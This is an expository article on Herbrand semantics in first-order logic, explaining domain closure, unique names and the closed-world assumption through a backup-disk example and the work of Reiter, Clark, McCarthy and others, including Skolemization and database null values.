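# Domain closure and unique names in Herbrand semantics: what happens when objects are unnamed, named twice or newly created

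## What Herbrand semantics assumes about names

Herbrand semantics is a way to interpret sentences in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Names in this logic, such as D1 for a particular disk, ordinarily refer to objects outside the language. In Herbrand semantics, the names are themselves the objects, so every object has a name and two different names never refer to the same object. Many databases, logic programs and automated planners work this way because it turns questions about an open-ended world into questions about a list of symbols. The approach is named after Jacques Herbrand (1908–1931), a French logician whose 1930 thesis contains the theorem behind it.

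Herbrand semantics assumes domain closure (every object has a name) and unique names (different names stand for different objects). Both assumptions hold for a complete inventory in which each item is labelled once. Domain closure fails if an item has no label, either because nobody registered it or because it has only just arrived. The unique names assumption fails if an item has two labels.

### Names, objects and models

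Take a software agent that looks after backups. It has records of two disks, D1 and D2. Both are encrypted and both hold a copy of the data, which gives six facts:

disk(D1), disk(D2), encrypted(D1), encrypted(D2), holds_copy(D1), holds_copy(D2).

The agent must respect a constraint, that every disk is encrypted:

∀x (disk(x) → encrypted(x)).

It also has a goal, that two distinct disks hold a copy:

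∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ disk(x) ∧ disk(y) ∧ holds_copy(x) ∧ holds_copy(y)).

Whether the six facts guarantee the constraint and the goal depends on which situations count as possible. Identifying those situations requires some definitions.

D1 and D2 are constants, symbols that each stand for a single object. Disk, encrypted and holds_copy are predicates, which stand for properties or relations. A language may also have function symbols, which build longer names from shorter ones. For example, applying the function symbol copy_of to D1 gives the name copy_of(D1). A ground term is a name without variables, such as D1 or copy_of(D1). A ground atom is a predicate applied to ground terms, such as encrypted(D1). The vocabulary of a set of sentences is the constants, function symbols and predicates that the sentences may use.

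The usual semantics, which goes back to Alfred Tarski, places very few limits on what names refer to. *The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming* (Denecker, Lierler and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of a structure. A structure has a domain, which can be any non-empty set, and assigns an element of the domain to each constant, a function on the domain to each function symbol, and a relation on the domain to each predicate. A structure that makes a set of sentences true is a model of them. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every model of the premises.

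This definition does not require each element of the domain to have a name, and it allows two constants to denote the same element. De Bruijn, Eiter and colleagues (2008) give a structure with both features in *Embedding Non-Ground Logic Programs into Autoepistemic Logic for Knowledge Base Combination*. The constants are a, b and c, and the domain is {k, l, m}. The constant a denotes k, while b and c both denote l. So b and c are aliases, two names for one object, and m is unnamed.

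Herbrand semantics rules such structures out. The Herbrand universe of a vocabulary is the set of all its ground terms. A Herbrand interpretation uses that set as its domain and lets every ground term stand for itself, so all that remains to choose is which ground atoms are true. Hinrichs and Genesereth (2006), in *Herbrand Logic*, accordingly define a Herbrand model as nothing more than a set of ground atoms. A "for all" sentence is true when it holds for every ground term, a "there exists" sentence when it holds for at least one. An equation between two ground terms is true only if they are the same string of symbols. (A vocabulary without constants would leave the domain empty, so the usual convention is to add one.)

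This makes the backup agent's question almost trivial. Two constants and three predicates give six ground atoms, hence 2⁶ = 64 Herbrand interpretations, and the six facts eliminate all but one. In the remaining interpretation, the constraint holds for D1 and D2, the only objects to check. The goal also holds, with D1 as x and D2 as y, because D1 and D2 are different symbols. Under Herbrand semantics, the facts therefore entail both the constraint and the goal.

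One reason people still restrict the domain to named individuals is that it lets them count models. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026), which concerns the prediction of missing facts, takes the named individuals of a knowledge base as a finite domain and counts the Herbrand interpretations that satisfy the axioms. Over unrestricted domains, that count would not be finite. The paper calls the restriction a domain-closure assumption and applies it only to the counting, so entailment keeps its ordinary meaning.

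Adding a single function symbol, copy_of, to the agent's vocabulary makes the Herbrand universe infinite. It then contains D1, copy_of(D1), copy_of(copy_of(D1)) and so on, even if the rack holds only two disks. The six facts do not determine whether copy_of(D1) is a disk or whether it is encrypted, so they no longer entail the constraint. Domain closure limits the objects to those with names, which can include objects the agent has no facts about.

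### Domain closure, unique names and the closed world

These two assumptions are often combined with the closed-world assumption, under which an atomic fact that cannot be derived is false. For example, if the timetable lists no train at 9:15, there is no train at 9:15. Herbrand semantics does not include this assumption, as Hinrichs and Genesereth show with a small example. Over a vocabulary with the predicate p and the constants a and b, the sentence p(a) has two Herbrand models, {p(a)} and {p(a), p(b)}, so it entails neither p(b) nor its negation.

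Each assumption can fail while the other two hold, as three versions of the backup example show. (Here the closed-world assumption concerns atoms such as encrypted(D1), and equations are a separate matter.)

| What fails | A case in which nothing else fails |
|---|---|
| Domain closure | D1 and D2 are different disks, and a third disk has no name |
| Unique names | D1 and D2 are two labels for one disk, and nothing else exists |
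| Closed-world assumption | D1 and D2 are different disks and nothing else exists, but D2 holds a copy that the agent's facts omit |

In the cases of the unnamed disk and the disk with two labels, the agent has all six of its facts, so there is no underivable atom about D1 or D2 that it could get wrong.

Raymond Reiter later wrote such assumptions as separate, explicit axioms. According to *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models*, domain closure and unique names alone make every model a Herbrand model, up to relabelling of its elements. Separate "completion" axioms then limit which atoms can be true. Denecker and colleagues likewise treat a restriction to Herbrand interpretations as shorthand for domain closure plus unique names. They explain that answer set programming, a rule language used mostly for search problems, normally imposes this restriction because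 the programmer knows all the relevant objects in advance and gives each exactly one ground term.

### An unnamed disk and a disk with two names

Now suppose the agent's facts are all correct but its inventory may be incomplete. In a structure that represents this case, the domain is {1, 2, 3}, D1 denotes 1, D2 denotes 2, and nothing denotes 3. All three elements are disks, but only 1 and 2 are encrypted and only 1 and 2 hold copies. All six facts and the goal are true in this structure, but the constraint is false because element 3 is an unencrypted disk. Under ordinary semantics, the facts therefore do not entail the constraint. No number of further facts about D1 and D2 would change this, because none of them would concern element 3.

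People often find this failure hard to see. In *The Herbrand Manifesto*, Genesereth and Kao recall a question from Stanford's doctoral examination in computer science: if a set of premises entails p(t) for every ground term t, does it entail ∀x p(x)? The most common answer was yes, which is correct under Herbrand semantics but wrong under ordinary semantics, where some unnamed element may lack p. Genesereth and Kao take the popularity of this answer as evidence that Herbrand semantics fits people's intuitions better.

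Herbrand semantics may match an intuition that every object has a name, but that intuition is a poor guide for an agent whose list of objects may be incomplete. The examination result is equally good evidence that people make this assumption without noticing.

The same gap appears with abstract objects. Lucas (2025), in *Semantic Properties of Computations Defined by Elementary Inference Systems*, considers a small program that classifies the numerals 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on, where s means "successor". Induction over the ground terms proves that every numeral is odd, or positive and even, or zero. Yet in ordinary logic the program's axioms do not entail that everything is odd, or positive and even, or zero, and a model-finding tool such as Mace4 can produce a structure in which the axioms are true and this sentence is false. The induction is a sound proof of the sentence only if there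 is nothing besides the numerals.

Genesereth and Kao use similar terms to show a drawback of domain closure. Take the infinite set p(0), p(s(0)), p(s(s(0))), ... together with ∃x ¬p(x). Under ordinary semantics the whole set is satisfiable, because an unnamed object can lack the property p. Under Herbrand semantics it is contradictory, because every possible value of x is already on the list. But any finite part of the set is satisfiable, because it leaves some term unmentioned, and p can be false of that term. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so no sound finite proof can derive a contradiction from the set.

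Aliases cause a different problem. Suppose a structure has the domain {1}, and D1 and D2 both denote 1. The one element is a disk, is encrypted and holds a copy. All six facts are again true, and so is the constraint, but the goal is false because it requires two different elements. This happens in practice when a system mounts one disk under two paths. The agent counts two backups, but a single hardware failure destroys both. Adding the premise D1 ≠ D2 would restore the conclusion about the goal but would not help with the constraint.

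### Herbrand's theorem

Herbrand semantics discards many structures. This was thought safe because, for one important class of sentences, the discarded structures make no difference to whether a model exists.

The sentences in question are clauses, which are disjunctions of atoms and negated atoms with every variable universally quantified at the front. The agent's constraint, "if x is a disk then x is encrypted", is a clause because it is equivalent to "x is not a disk, or x is encrypted". In its modern form, Herbrand's theorem is that a set of clauses without equality has a model exactly when it has a Herbrand model.

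One direction is immediate, because a Herbrand model is a model. For the other direction, the University of Miami's course notes *The Herbrand Universe and Herbrand Base* give a short argument. It takes any model M of the clauses and builds a Herbrand interpretation H in which a ground atom is true exactly when it is true in M. Suppose the variables in a clause are replaced with ground terms. Those terms denote elements of M, and the clause is true in M for all elements, so the resulting instance is true in M. At least one of its literals (an atom or negated atom) is therefore true in M, and also in H, because H and M agree on every ground atom. This holds for any choice of ground terms, and the domain of H contains only ground terms, so the clause is true in H.

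The construction drops element 3 from the structure with the unnamed disk. A universal sentence that was true of all three elements stays true of the remaining two. In the structure with the alias, the construction splits the single disk into two, D1 and D2, with identical properties. No clause without an equality sign can distinguish one disk with two names from two disks with identical properties.

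The theorem fails when the language includes equality. The sentence D1 = D2 has an ordinary model, in which both constants denote one disk, but no Herbrand model, because D1 and D2 are different strings. The proof fails at the step where H copies the truth values of M, because the truth values of equations in H are already fixed.

Wirth (2015), in *Herbrand's Fundamental Theorem*, explains that the result in chapter 5 of Herbrand's thesis concerns derivability. For a given formula, Herbrand described how to produce a list of quantifier-free formulas such that the original has a proof exactly when some formula on the list is valid in propositional logic. He accepted only finite models, so he would not have stated the theorem in terms of infinite Herbrand universes. The theorem is connected to the existence of models through Leopold Löwenheim's earlier work, from 1915.

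Herbrand used a finite set of terms up to a certain height, which he called a *champ fini*, instead of an infinite universe. *Lectures on Jacques Herbrand as a Logician* (2009) defines the set of order n as the terms of height less than n, where a constant has height 1 and each function symbol adds 1. For the backup vocabulary with copy_of, the set of order 2 is {D1, D2}, and order 3 adds copy_of(D1) and copy_of(D2). Herbrand then replaced each "for all" with a conjunction over the set and each "there exists" with a disjunction, which computer scientists now call grounding. The *Lectures* caution that this replacement preserves meaning only if the terms cover the whole domain. Otherwise, it restricts the quantifiers to the elements that the terms denote. This caution applies to every modern system that grounds its sentences.

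### Existential sentences and Skolem constants

The restriction to clauses matters, and a pair of sentences is enough to show it:

p(a), ∃x ¬p(x).

The sentences p(a) and ∃x ¬p(x) have an ordinary model but no Herbrand model. For an ordinary model, let the domain be {0, 1}, let a denote 0, and let p be true of 0 only. The Herbrand universe of this vocabulary is {a}, so there are only two Herbrand interpretations. The first sentence fails in the one where p(a) is false, and the second fails in the one where p(a) is true, because the universe has no other element that could lack p.

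This does not contradict the theorem, because ∃x ¬p(x) is not a clause. Skolemization, named after Thoralf Skolem, who stated the method explicitly in 1928, turns it into one by naming the object that is said to exist. It replaces ∃x ¬p(x) with ¬p(c), where c is a constant that occurs nowhere else. The Herbrand universe grows to {a, c}, and the interpretation in which p(a) is the only true atom satisfies both sentences. The constant has to be new because reusing a would produce p(a) and ¬p(a), a contradiction that the original sentences do not contain.

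When "there exists" stands inside "for all", a constant is not enough, because the object may vary. Skolemization therefore turns ∀x ∃y Q(x, y) into ∀x Q(x, g(x)), where g is a new function symbol and g(x) denotes a suitable y for each x. The Herbrand universe is then infinite.

Skolemization preserves the existence of a model but not meaning. Lucas repeats a textbook illustration in which P(a) replaces ∃x P(x). In a structure with the domain {1, 2}, where a denotes 1 and P is true only of 2, the original is true and the replacement is false. He also points out that a set of sentences with no Herbrand model can gain one through Skolemization, as the pair above did. Under ordinary semantics, a contradictory set stays contradictory. A programmer who Skolemizes a specification and then reads the result under Herbrand semantics therefore implicitly adds an object to the world.

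To test whether premises entail a conclusion, theorem provers commonly add the conclusion's negation and search for a contradiction. The negation of the backup agent's constraint is ∃x (disk(x) ∧ ¬encrypted(x)), which Skolemization turns into disk(c) and ¬encrypted(c). These are consistent with the six facts, so the prover finds no contradiction and does not report the constraint as proved. The constant c is a temporary name for the unregistered disk in the earlier structure.

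Suppose another program grounds the negated constraint over D1 and D2 instead. It obtains "D1 is an unencrypted disk, or D2 is an unencrypted disk", which contradicts the facts, so it reports the constraint as proved. Both programs are correct under their own semantics, but only the first allows for a disk outside the inventory.

The goal contains an inequality, so its negation says that any two disks holding a copy are the same disk. Together with the six facts, this implies D1 = D2. A prover with proper rules for equality derives no contradiction from this, but under Herbrand semantics D1 = D2 is false by definition.

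### Mounting a new disk

So far the vocabulary has stayed the same. Suppose that somebody now mounts another disk, and the agent adds the constant D3.

In ordinary logic, adding a constant to the vocabulary never changes which sentences in the old vocabulary follow from the existing premises. In Herbrand semantics it can, because every new name is also a new object. Hinrichs and Genesereth illustrate this with the pair p(a), ∃x ¬p(x), which is unsatisfiable if a is the only constant in the vocabulary but satisfiable once the vocabulary also includes b. They therefore define Herbrand entailment relative to a vocabulary chosen in advance. If the vocabulary were just the symbols in the premises, deleting a premise could make a satisfiable set unsatisfiable. The set p(a), ¬p(b), ∃x ¬p(x) has a Herbrand model, but deleting ¬p(b) would also remove b from the universe, and the remaining two sentences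 would have no Herbrand model.

With D3 in the vocabulary, the backup agent has nine ground atoms. Its six facts settle six of them and leave disk(D3), encrypted(D3) and holds_copy(D3) open, so there are now eight Herbrand models instead of one. In two of the eight, D3 is an unencrypted disk, so the facts no longer entail the constraint. The agent has lost this conclusion by adding a name, without retracting any premise or learning anything else about D3. Once it records disk(D3), four models remain, and the constraint fails in two of them. If it then learns that D3 is not encrypted, the constraint is false. The goal still holds throughout, since D1 and D2 are still two different disks with a copy each.

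A closed-world assumption would change the agent's conclusions but not improve them. While disk(D3) is underivable, the agent treats it as false and still regards the constraint as satisfied. When disk(D3) is added to the record but encrypted(D3) is not, the agent concludes that D3 is unencrypted and the constraint is violated, even if the disk is encrypted and the record is just out of date.

Under the closed-world assumption, a new fact can overturn a conclusion, but under Herbrand semantics alone, only a new name can. Adding premises without changing the vocabulary can only eliminate Herbrand models, so everything the earlier premises entailed still follows. If D3 had been in the vocabulary from the beginning, the six facts would not have entailed the constraint.

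## Domain closure and unique names written as axioms (1978–1991)

Herbrand semantics builds domain closure and unique names into its definition of an interpretation, so nobody can adopt one without the other. From 1978, researchers in databases and logic programming wrote the two assumptions as separate sentences of ordinary logic, so anyone could leave one out and see which conclusions depended on it.

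A database stores positive facts, such as "supplier A supplies part p1". Its users also expect negative and general answers, such as "A does not supply p2" or "every disk is encrypted". Positive facts do not entail these answers under ordinary semantics, so a program that gives them relies on unstated assumptions. Researchers wrote domain closure and unique names as axioms to make such assumptions explicit.

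Raymond Reiter wanted to write domain closure and unique names as axioms so that people could prove query programs correct. Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, treats a database as a set of sentences and counts an answer as correct when those sentences entail it. A program is then sound if it returns only correct answers, and complete if it returns all of them. Failing to prove a sentence leaves its truth unknown, so answering "no" requires a proof of the negation.

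### The closed-world rule

Reiter's 1978 paper "On Closed World Data Bases" dealt with negative facts by stating the closed-world assumption as a rule of inference, under which one infers the negation of any ground atom that the database does not entail.

The rule makes queries easy to evaluate because it fixes the truth value of every ground atom. The answers to "A or B" are then the answers to A together with the answers to B, and the answers to "not A" are all the remaining candidates. Without the rule, a database can entail "A or B" without entailing either A or B, so a program cannot evaluate the two separately.

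Disjunctive facts break the rule. Suppose a log shows that one of two disks is encrypted but not which one:

encrypted(D1) ∨ encrypted(D2).

This entails neither atom, so the rule yields both negations, which contradict the log. Reiter proved that the rule never causes a contradiction in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are clauses with at most one unnegated atom, such as plain facts and simple "if" rules.

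He later replaced the rule with axioms that tolerate disjunctions. As *Relational Theories* restates them, the completion axiom for a predicate lists every constant to which some fact, even a disjunctive one, applies the predicate. For the log entry, the axiom is

∀x (encrypted(x) → x = D1 ∨ x = D2).

This leaves open which disk is encrypted and excludes everything else.

### Clark's equality theory

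Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, started from a program. His query evaluator was a theorem prover for Horn clauses with one extra rule, which infers ¬P when every possible proof of P fails. Clark justified the rule by showing that every negative fact it yields also follows from a "completed" database, in which the clauses for each predicate become a full definition. The facts encrypted(D1) and encrypted(D2), for instance, become

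∀x (encrypted(x) ↔ x = D1 ∨ x = D2).

When asked whether D3 is encrypted, this program tries to match D3 with D1 and then with D2. Both attempts fail because the symbols differ, so it infers ¬encrypted(D3). But the completed definition alone does not entail this, because D3 might be another name for D1. The inference also needs D3 ≠ D1 and D3 ≠ D2.

Clark therefore added axioms about equality. Besides the usual ones (everything equals itself, equals can replace equals, and so on), his equality theory has three schemas, each of which stands for many axioms of the same shape:

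1. f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≠ g(y₁, …, yₘ) whenever f and g are different symbols. Constants count as function symbols without arguments, so this covers D1 ≠ D2 and copy_of(x) ≠ D1.
2. f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(y₁, …, yₙ) → x₁ = y₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ = yₙ. If two copies are identical, so are their originals.
3. x ≠ t(x) whenever t(x) is a longer term that contains x. Nothing is a copy of itself, or a copy of a copy of itself.

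The schemas follow the steps of unification, the procedure the prover uses to match terms. Unification fails when two constants or function symbols differ, compares compound terms argument by argument, and never matches a variable with a longer term that contains it.

For named objects, the first two schemas already amount to the unique names assumption. For example, the second schema reduces copy_of(copy_of(D1)) = copy_of(D1) to copy_of(D1) = D1, which the first schema rules out. Any equation between two different ground terms fails in the same way.

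The third schema therefore matters only for unnamed objects. Without it, a structure could contain an unnamed disk that is its own copy. Even with it, a structure can contain unnamed objects. One example consists of the Herbrand universe for D1, D2 and copy_of plus a row of extra elements, one for each integer, in which each element is the copy of the one before it. This structure satisfies all three schemas, but no ground term denotes any of the extra elements. Clark's equality theory thus provides unique names without domain closure.

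Clark's rule also has a computational advantage over Reiter's. In a survey of logic programming, Apt rejects Reiter's closed-world rule as ineffective, meaning that no algorithm can carry it out in general. In a language with function symbols, the search for a proof may never end, and no general method can confirm that an atom is underivable. Clark's rule, negation as failure, infers an atom's negation only when the search has ended without a proof.

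### Reiter's domain closure axiom

Domain closure got its own axiom in Reiter's 1980 paper "Equality and Domain Closure in First-Order Databases". For a database without function symbols whose constants are c1, …, cp, the axiom is

∀x (x = c1 ∨ … ∨ x = cp).

For the backup agent with two disks, this is ∀x (x = D1 ∨ x = D2). The axiom turns "for all" into a finite conjunction. Let φ(x) be any formula. If φ holds for everything, it holds for D1 and D2. Conversely, suppose that φ(D1) and φ(D2) are true, and take any object x. By the axiom, x is D1 or D2, so φ(x) is true as well. Hence

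∀x φ(x) ↔ φ(D1) ∧ φ(D2),

and "there exists" becomes a disjunction in the same way. The agent's constraint, that every disk is encrypted, now reduces to two statements about D1 and D2, and the agent's six facts entail both. This equivalence is what a program assumes when it grounds a sentence over its list of names.

This derivation doesn't require D1 and D2 to be different, so the constraint follows even if they name the same disk. The agent's goal of two distinct disks still needs the separate axiom D1 ≠ D2. With that axiom and domain closure, there are exactly two objects. For p constants, domain closure takes one long sentence, while unique names takes p(p − 1)/2 inequalities, or 499,500 for a thousand constants.

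The explicit axiom also differs from Herbrand semantics when a new disk arrives. Suppose somebody mounts D3, and the agent records disk(D3) but keeps the old axiom. The agent's premises now entail that D3 is D1 or D2, and therefore that D3 is encrypted. If the agent also adds D3 ≠ D1 and D3 ≠ D2, its premises become contradictory. It has to replace the old axiom with a longer one. Under Herbrand semantics, the domain grows with the vocabulary, so the same revision happens without any visible change to the premises.

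Domain closure can force a theorem prover to split any step about an arbitrary object into p cases. Reiter showed that the prover can ignore the axiom if two operations on tables supply its effect afterwards. These generalize projection and division from relational algebra, the standard set of operations for combining database tables. Projection deletes a column, and division finds the entries that occur with every item on a given list.

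Suppose a table records payroll on D1, payroll on D2 and email on D1. Deleting the disk column gives payroll and email, the datasets that are on at least one disk. Dividing the table by the list {D1, D2} gives payroll, the only dataset that is on every disk. Division is correct only if the list contains every disk.

Reiter had to generalize these operations because a database may contain disjunctions. If the agent also knows that the photos are on D1 or on D2, the prover can return the indefinite answer "(photos, D1) or (photos, D2)". Generalized projection deletes the disk from both halves, leaving photos as a definite answer that ordinary projection over the certain rows would miss.

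Division has to check combinations of disks because, under domain closure, the database entails "dataset a is on every disk, or dataset b is on every disk" exactly when it entails "a is on d, or b is on e" for every choice of disks d and e. With two disks there are four combinations. This follows from writing each "every disk" as a conjunction and distributing the "or" over it.

Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, lists domain closure, unique names and the closed-world assumption as the three assumptions that turn a first-order theory into a database. He considered the closed-world assumption by far the hardest to formalize, and thought that John McCarthy's work on circumscription had captured it. The published version, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, keeps all three but changes the closed-world assumption from a rule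 of inference into a statement that the only possible instances of a relation are those the database implies.

### Domain circumscription

Reiter's axiom states as fact that nothing else exists, which an agent can rarely know. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) treats closure as a conjecture that further facts can overturn.

McCarthy's example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. Somebody proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one. Ruling out bridges would still leave other options, such as a helicopter. No list of exclusions would be complete, so he looked for a general way to conclude that the objects required by the facts are the only ones.

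Let A be the conjunction of the known facts, and let Φ(x) be any formula that might pick out part of the domain. Domain circumscription adds every sentence of the form

Axiom(Φ) ∧ A^Φ → ∀x Φ(x).

Axiom(Φ) means that every object denoted by a constant satisfies Φ, and that applying a function symbol to objects that satisfy Φ gives an object that satisfies Φ. A^Φ is A with its quantifiers restricted to objects that satisfy Φ. The schema therefore means that if some part of the domain contains all the named objects and A is true in that part alone, then that part is the whole domain.

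For the backup agent, A is the six facts. Let Φ(x) be "x = D1 ∨ x = D2". Axiom(Φ) is true because D1 and D2 both satisfy Φ. A contains no quantifiers, so A^Φ is just A. The schema then yields ∀x (x = D1 ∨ x = D2), which is Reiter's domain closure axiom, and the constraint follows as before.

If an audit then finds that some disk is unencrypted, without identifying it, A gains the sentence ∃x (disk(x) ∧ ¬encrypted(x)). This sentence is false when restricted to D1 and D2, so the earlier choice of Φ no longer yields a conclusion. But if e is any unencrypted disk, the wider formula "x = D1 ∨ x = D2 ∨ x = e" satisfies both conditions, and the agent concludes that nothing exists besides D1, D2 and e. It has dropped the constraint and now conjectures that exactly one unregistered object exists. Nobody had to retract an axiom by hand, because adding the new fact to A also changed the schema.

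Domain circumscription does not imply unique names. It compares a structure only with its smaller substructures, in which D1 and D2 each denote the same element as before, so it does not determine whether they denote one disk or two.

McCarthy remarks that this kind of closure is a rule of inference in puzzles but a rule of conjecture in life. Someone solving the puzzle may assume there is no bridge, because puzzles have that convention. On a real riverbank, the absence of a bridge is a hypothesis, and a program can act on it at once or look for further facts first. The backup agent would look for further facts by scanning for other disks before it reports that all of them are encrypted.

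Circumscription can also make consistent facts inconsistent. It is meant to select minimal models, which contain no smaller model of the same facts, but McCarthy notes, citing Martin Davis, that minimal models do not always exist. One example is the theory of a sequence in which every event has a later one, with no constants in the vocabulary. Removing any single event e leaves a sequence of the same kind, so the schema implies that everything is different from e, including e itself, which is a contradiction.

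### Function symbols and induction

Reiter's axiom works because a database without function symbols has finitely many ground terms. If the vocabulary includes copy_of, the list of alternatives in the axiom never ends:

x = D1 ∨ x = D2 ∨ x = copy_of(D1) ∨ x = copy_of(D2) ∨ …

First-order logic has no infinitely long sentences, and no set of finite ones can exclude every unnamed object if the terms all denote different objects. Suppose some set of first-order axioms is true of the Herbrand universe and does exclude them. Adding a new constant c and the inequalities c ≠ D1, c ≠ D2, c ≠ copy_of(D1) and so on for all the old terms should then produce a contradiction. But a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these inequalities, and those are all true if c denotes some longer term. There is no such proof, so by Gödel's completeness theorem the enlarged set has a model, in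 which c denotes an object without an old name.

This argument also applies to domain circumscription, whose schema is an infinite set of first-order sentences. When the vocabulary consists of 0 and a successor function and no further facts are given, McCarthy's schema becomes the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of anything with the property also has it, then everything has it. But the schema covers only properties that a formula of the language can express, and no formula expresses having a name.

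Denecker, in *Extending Classical Logic with Inductive Definitions*, gets past this limit by extending first-order logic. His version of domain closure has two parts. The first is an inductive definition of a predicate U, with one rule for each constant and each function symbol. For the backup vocabulary, the rules are:

- U(D1)
- U(D2)
- U(copy_of(x)) ← U(x)

An inductive definition makes U true only of the objects that these rules reach in finitely many steps, so U is true of exactly the named objects. The second part is the assertion ∀x U(x), that every object is named.

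The definition and the axiom have to stay separate. If ∀x U(x) were one more rule of the definition, U would be true of everything by stipulation, and the axiom would exclude nothing. If the rules were ordinary implications, U could be true of objects that the rules never reach. With the inductive definition, the axiom excludes the endless row of unnamed copies that satisfied Clark's schemas, because no constant denotes any element of the row and the rules therefore never reach it.

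For 0 and successor, Denecker's axiom is equivalent to Peano's second-order induction axiom, which covers all sets of numbers, including those that no formula defines. Together with unique names, it makes every model a Herbrand interpretation up to relabelling. But no proof procedure can derive every consequence of such theories.

### Queries that do not depend on the domain

Database researchers also found a way to need less closure, by restricting which questions people may ask. Suppose the agent's tables list D1 and D2 as disks and as encrypted, and somebody asks whether everything is encrypted:

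∀x encrypted(x).

The answer is yes if the domain is {D1, D2}, but no if the domain also includes a printer that appears in no table, even though the tables are the same. A request for everything that is not encrypted is a bigger problem, because it has infinitely many answers over an infinite domain.

A query is domain-independent if its answer depends only on the tables. More exactly, for any given table contents, the query must have the same answer over every domain that includes all the constants in the tables and the query. A program can then evaluate the query over just those constants, known as the active domain, without checking what else exists.

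No algorithm can decide for every query whether it is domain-independent, so researchers looked for conditions on a query's form that guarantee domain independence. Allen Van Gelder and Rodney Topor published an influential set of conditions in 1991, with a method for translating queries that meet them into relational algebra. A related, simpler condition, called safe-range, requires every variable to take its values from a table or from a constant in the query.

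To check this, one first rewrites "for all x, φ" as "there is no x such that not φ". An atom such as disk(x) restricts x to the entries of a table, and x = D1 restricts it to one constant. A conjunction restricts a variable if either side does, a disjunction only if both sides do, and a negation never does. The query passes if every quantified variable is restricted within its quantifier's scope and every free variable is restricted in the query as a whole.

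The agent's constraint passes. In its rewritten form, it is

¬∃x (disk(x) ∧ ¬encrypted(x)),

where disk(x) restricts x. By contrast, ∀x encrypted(x) becomes ¬∃x ¬encrypted(x), where nothing does. The test also rejects some harmless queries, such as ∃x (disk(x) ∨ ¬disk(x)), which is true in every non-empty domain. This costs no expressive power, because every domain-independent query has a safe-range equivalent.

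The answer to the constraint therefore remains yes when objects that appear in no table are added to the domain, provided that they really belong in none. These can include a printer, a cable or any number of unnamed objects.

If the rack also holds a third, unencrypted disk that nobody registered, the constraint is false of the actual rack, but the query still returns yes because it looks for disks only in the disk table. The error is in the table itself, so domain independence does not prevent it. That property compares different domains while the tables stay fixed, and it defines the correct answer as whatever the tables imply.

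What the agent needs is the completion axiom for one predicate:

∀x (disk(x) → x = D1 ∨ x = D2).

Under ordinary semantics, this sentence and the six facts entail the constraint, with no assumption about unique names. The sentence is much weaker than domain closure, since it allows unnamed objects of every kind except disks. It can rule out unnamed disks because it quantifies over all objects. The closed-world rule of 1978 cannot do this, since it yields only negations of ground atoms, and no ground atom is about an unnamed disk.

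Reiter relies on this kind of closure in his 1983 supplier database. Every quantifier in a query ranges over a type such as SUPPLIER or PART, and each type has an axiom that lists its members. He includes no closure axiom for the whole domain, but he still needs unique names for negative answers. In his tables, A supplies p1 and B supplies p2. Concluding that B does not supply p1 requires both A ≠ B and p1 ≠ p2, because B would supply p1 if A and B were the same supplier or p1 and p2 were the same part.

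## Names that may denote the same object (1983–2025)

In the supplier database, we can reasonably assume that the known suppliers A and B are different. Databases record an unidentified supplier with a null value, a placeholder for something that exists but is unknown. Assuming that this supplier differs from the known ones is much less reasonable, because it may already have a name elsewhere in the tables.

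### An unknown supplier

Suppose that some supplier supplies part p3, but nobody knows which. It could be A, B or somebody else:

∃x (supplier(x) ∧ supplies(x, p3)).

Reiter names this supplier w and records the facts supplier(w) and supplies(w, p3). The null value w is therefore a Skolem constant, like the constant c that stood for the unregistered disk.

The new facts change two axioms. The list of suppliers and the list of deliveries each gain one alternative:

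∀x (supplier(x) ↔ x = A ∨ x = B ∨ x = w)

∀x ∀y (supplies(x, y) ↔ (x = A ∧ y = p1) ∨ (x = B ∧ y = p2) ∨ (x = w ∧ y = p3)).

Reiter keeps the inequality between A and B and those among the three parts, but adds none between w and A or between w and B. Only this omission distinguishes a null from an ordinary constant.

By the axiom for deliveries, A supplies p2 only if one of these is true:

- A = A and p2 = p1
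- A = B and p2 = p2
- A = w and p2 = p3

Each line contains an equation that the inequalities rule out, so "A does not supply p2" still follows, whoever w is. For p3, the last line becomes "A = w and p3 = p3", which is true if w is A, so the database no longer entails "A does not supply p3". This is the right result because w supplies p3, so proving that A does not would also prove that w is not A, and nobody knows whether that is true.

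If somebody later learns that w is neither A nor B, they can restore the negative answer by adding w ≠ A and w ≠ B. If p2 also has an unknown supplier, that supplier needs a fresh name, w′, because reusing w would assume that one supplier supplies both parts. Someone who knows that the two suppliers are different can add w ≠ w′ without knowing who either one is.

Earlier treatments of nulls often used a third truth value, "unknown". This gives odd results for a sentence such as "A supplies p3 or A does not supply p3". Both halves are unknown, so the whole comes out as unknown, although it is true whoever w is. In Reiter's version the sentence is true in every model. But his axioms merely lack some inequalities and do not express that w is unknown, so they cannot handle a query for the *known* suppliers of p3. For that he refers to a modal logic by Hector Levesque. (In a logic with standard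 names, a fixed stock of names with exactly one per object, w would be a constant whose standard name is unknown.)

### Evaluating queries with nulls

Reiter's evaluation method splits a query into parts and combines their answers. He first moves every negation inward until it applies to a single atom. The remaining steps are:

| Part of the query | Operation |
|---|---|
| "and" | Intersect the two sets of answers |
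| "or" | Unite the two sets of answers |
| "there exists" | Delete the column (projection) |
| "for all" | Divide by the list of members of the type |
| Atom | Look it up in the table |
| Negated atom | Keep the tuples that disagree with every row of the table |

Two rows disagree if equating them position by position would contradict an inequality. To test this, the program groups the names that would have to denote the same object and checks whether any group contains two names known to denote different objects. Equating (A, p2) with (w, p3) puts p2 and p3 in one group, so these rows disagree. Equating (A, p3) with (w, p3) only requires A = w, so these rows do not disagree.

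The program has to compare whole rows, not one column at a time. Suppose a table of competitors contains only the row (A, B). To decide whether w competes with itself, the program compares (w, w) with that row. w could be A, and w could be B, but equating the whole rows would put A and B in the same group. The rows therefore disagree, and the program correctly concludes that w does not compete with itself.

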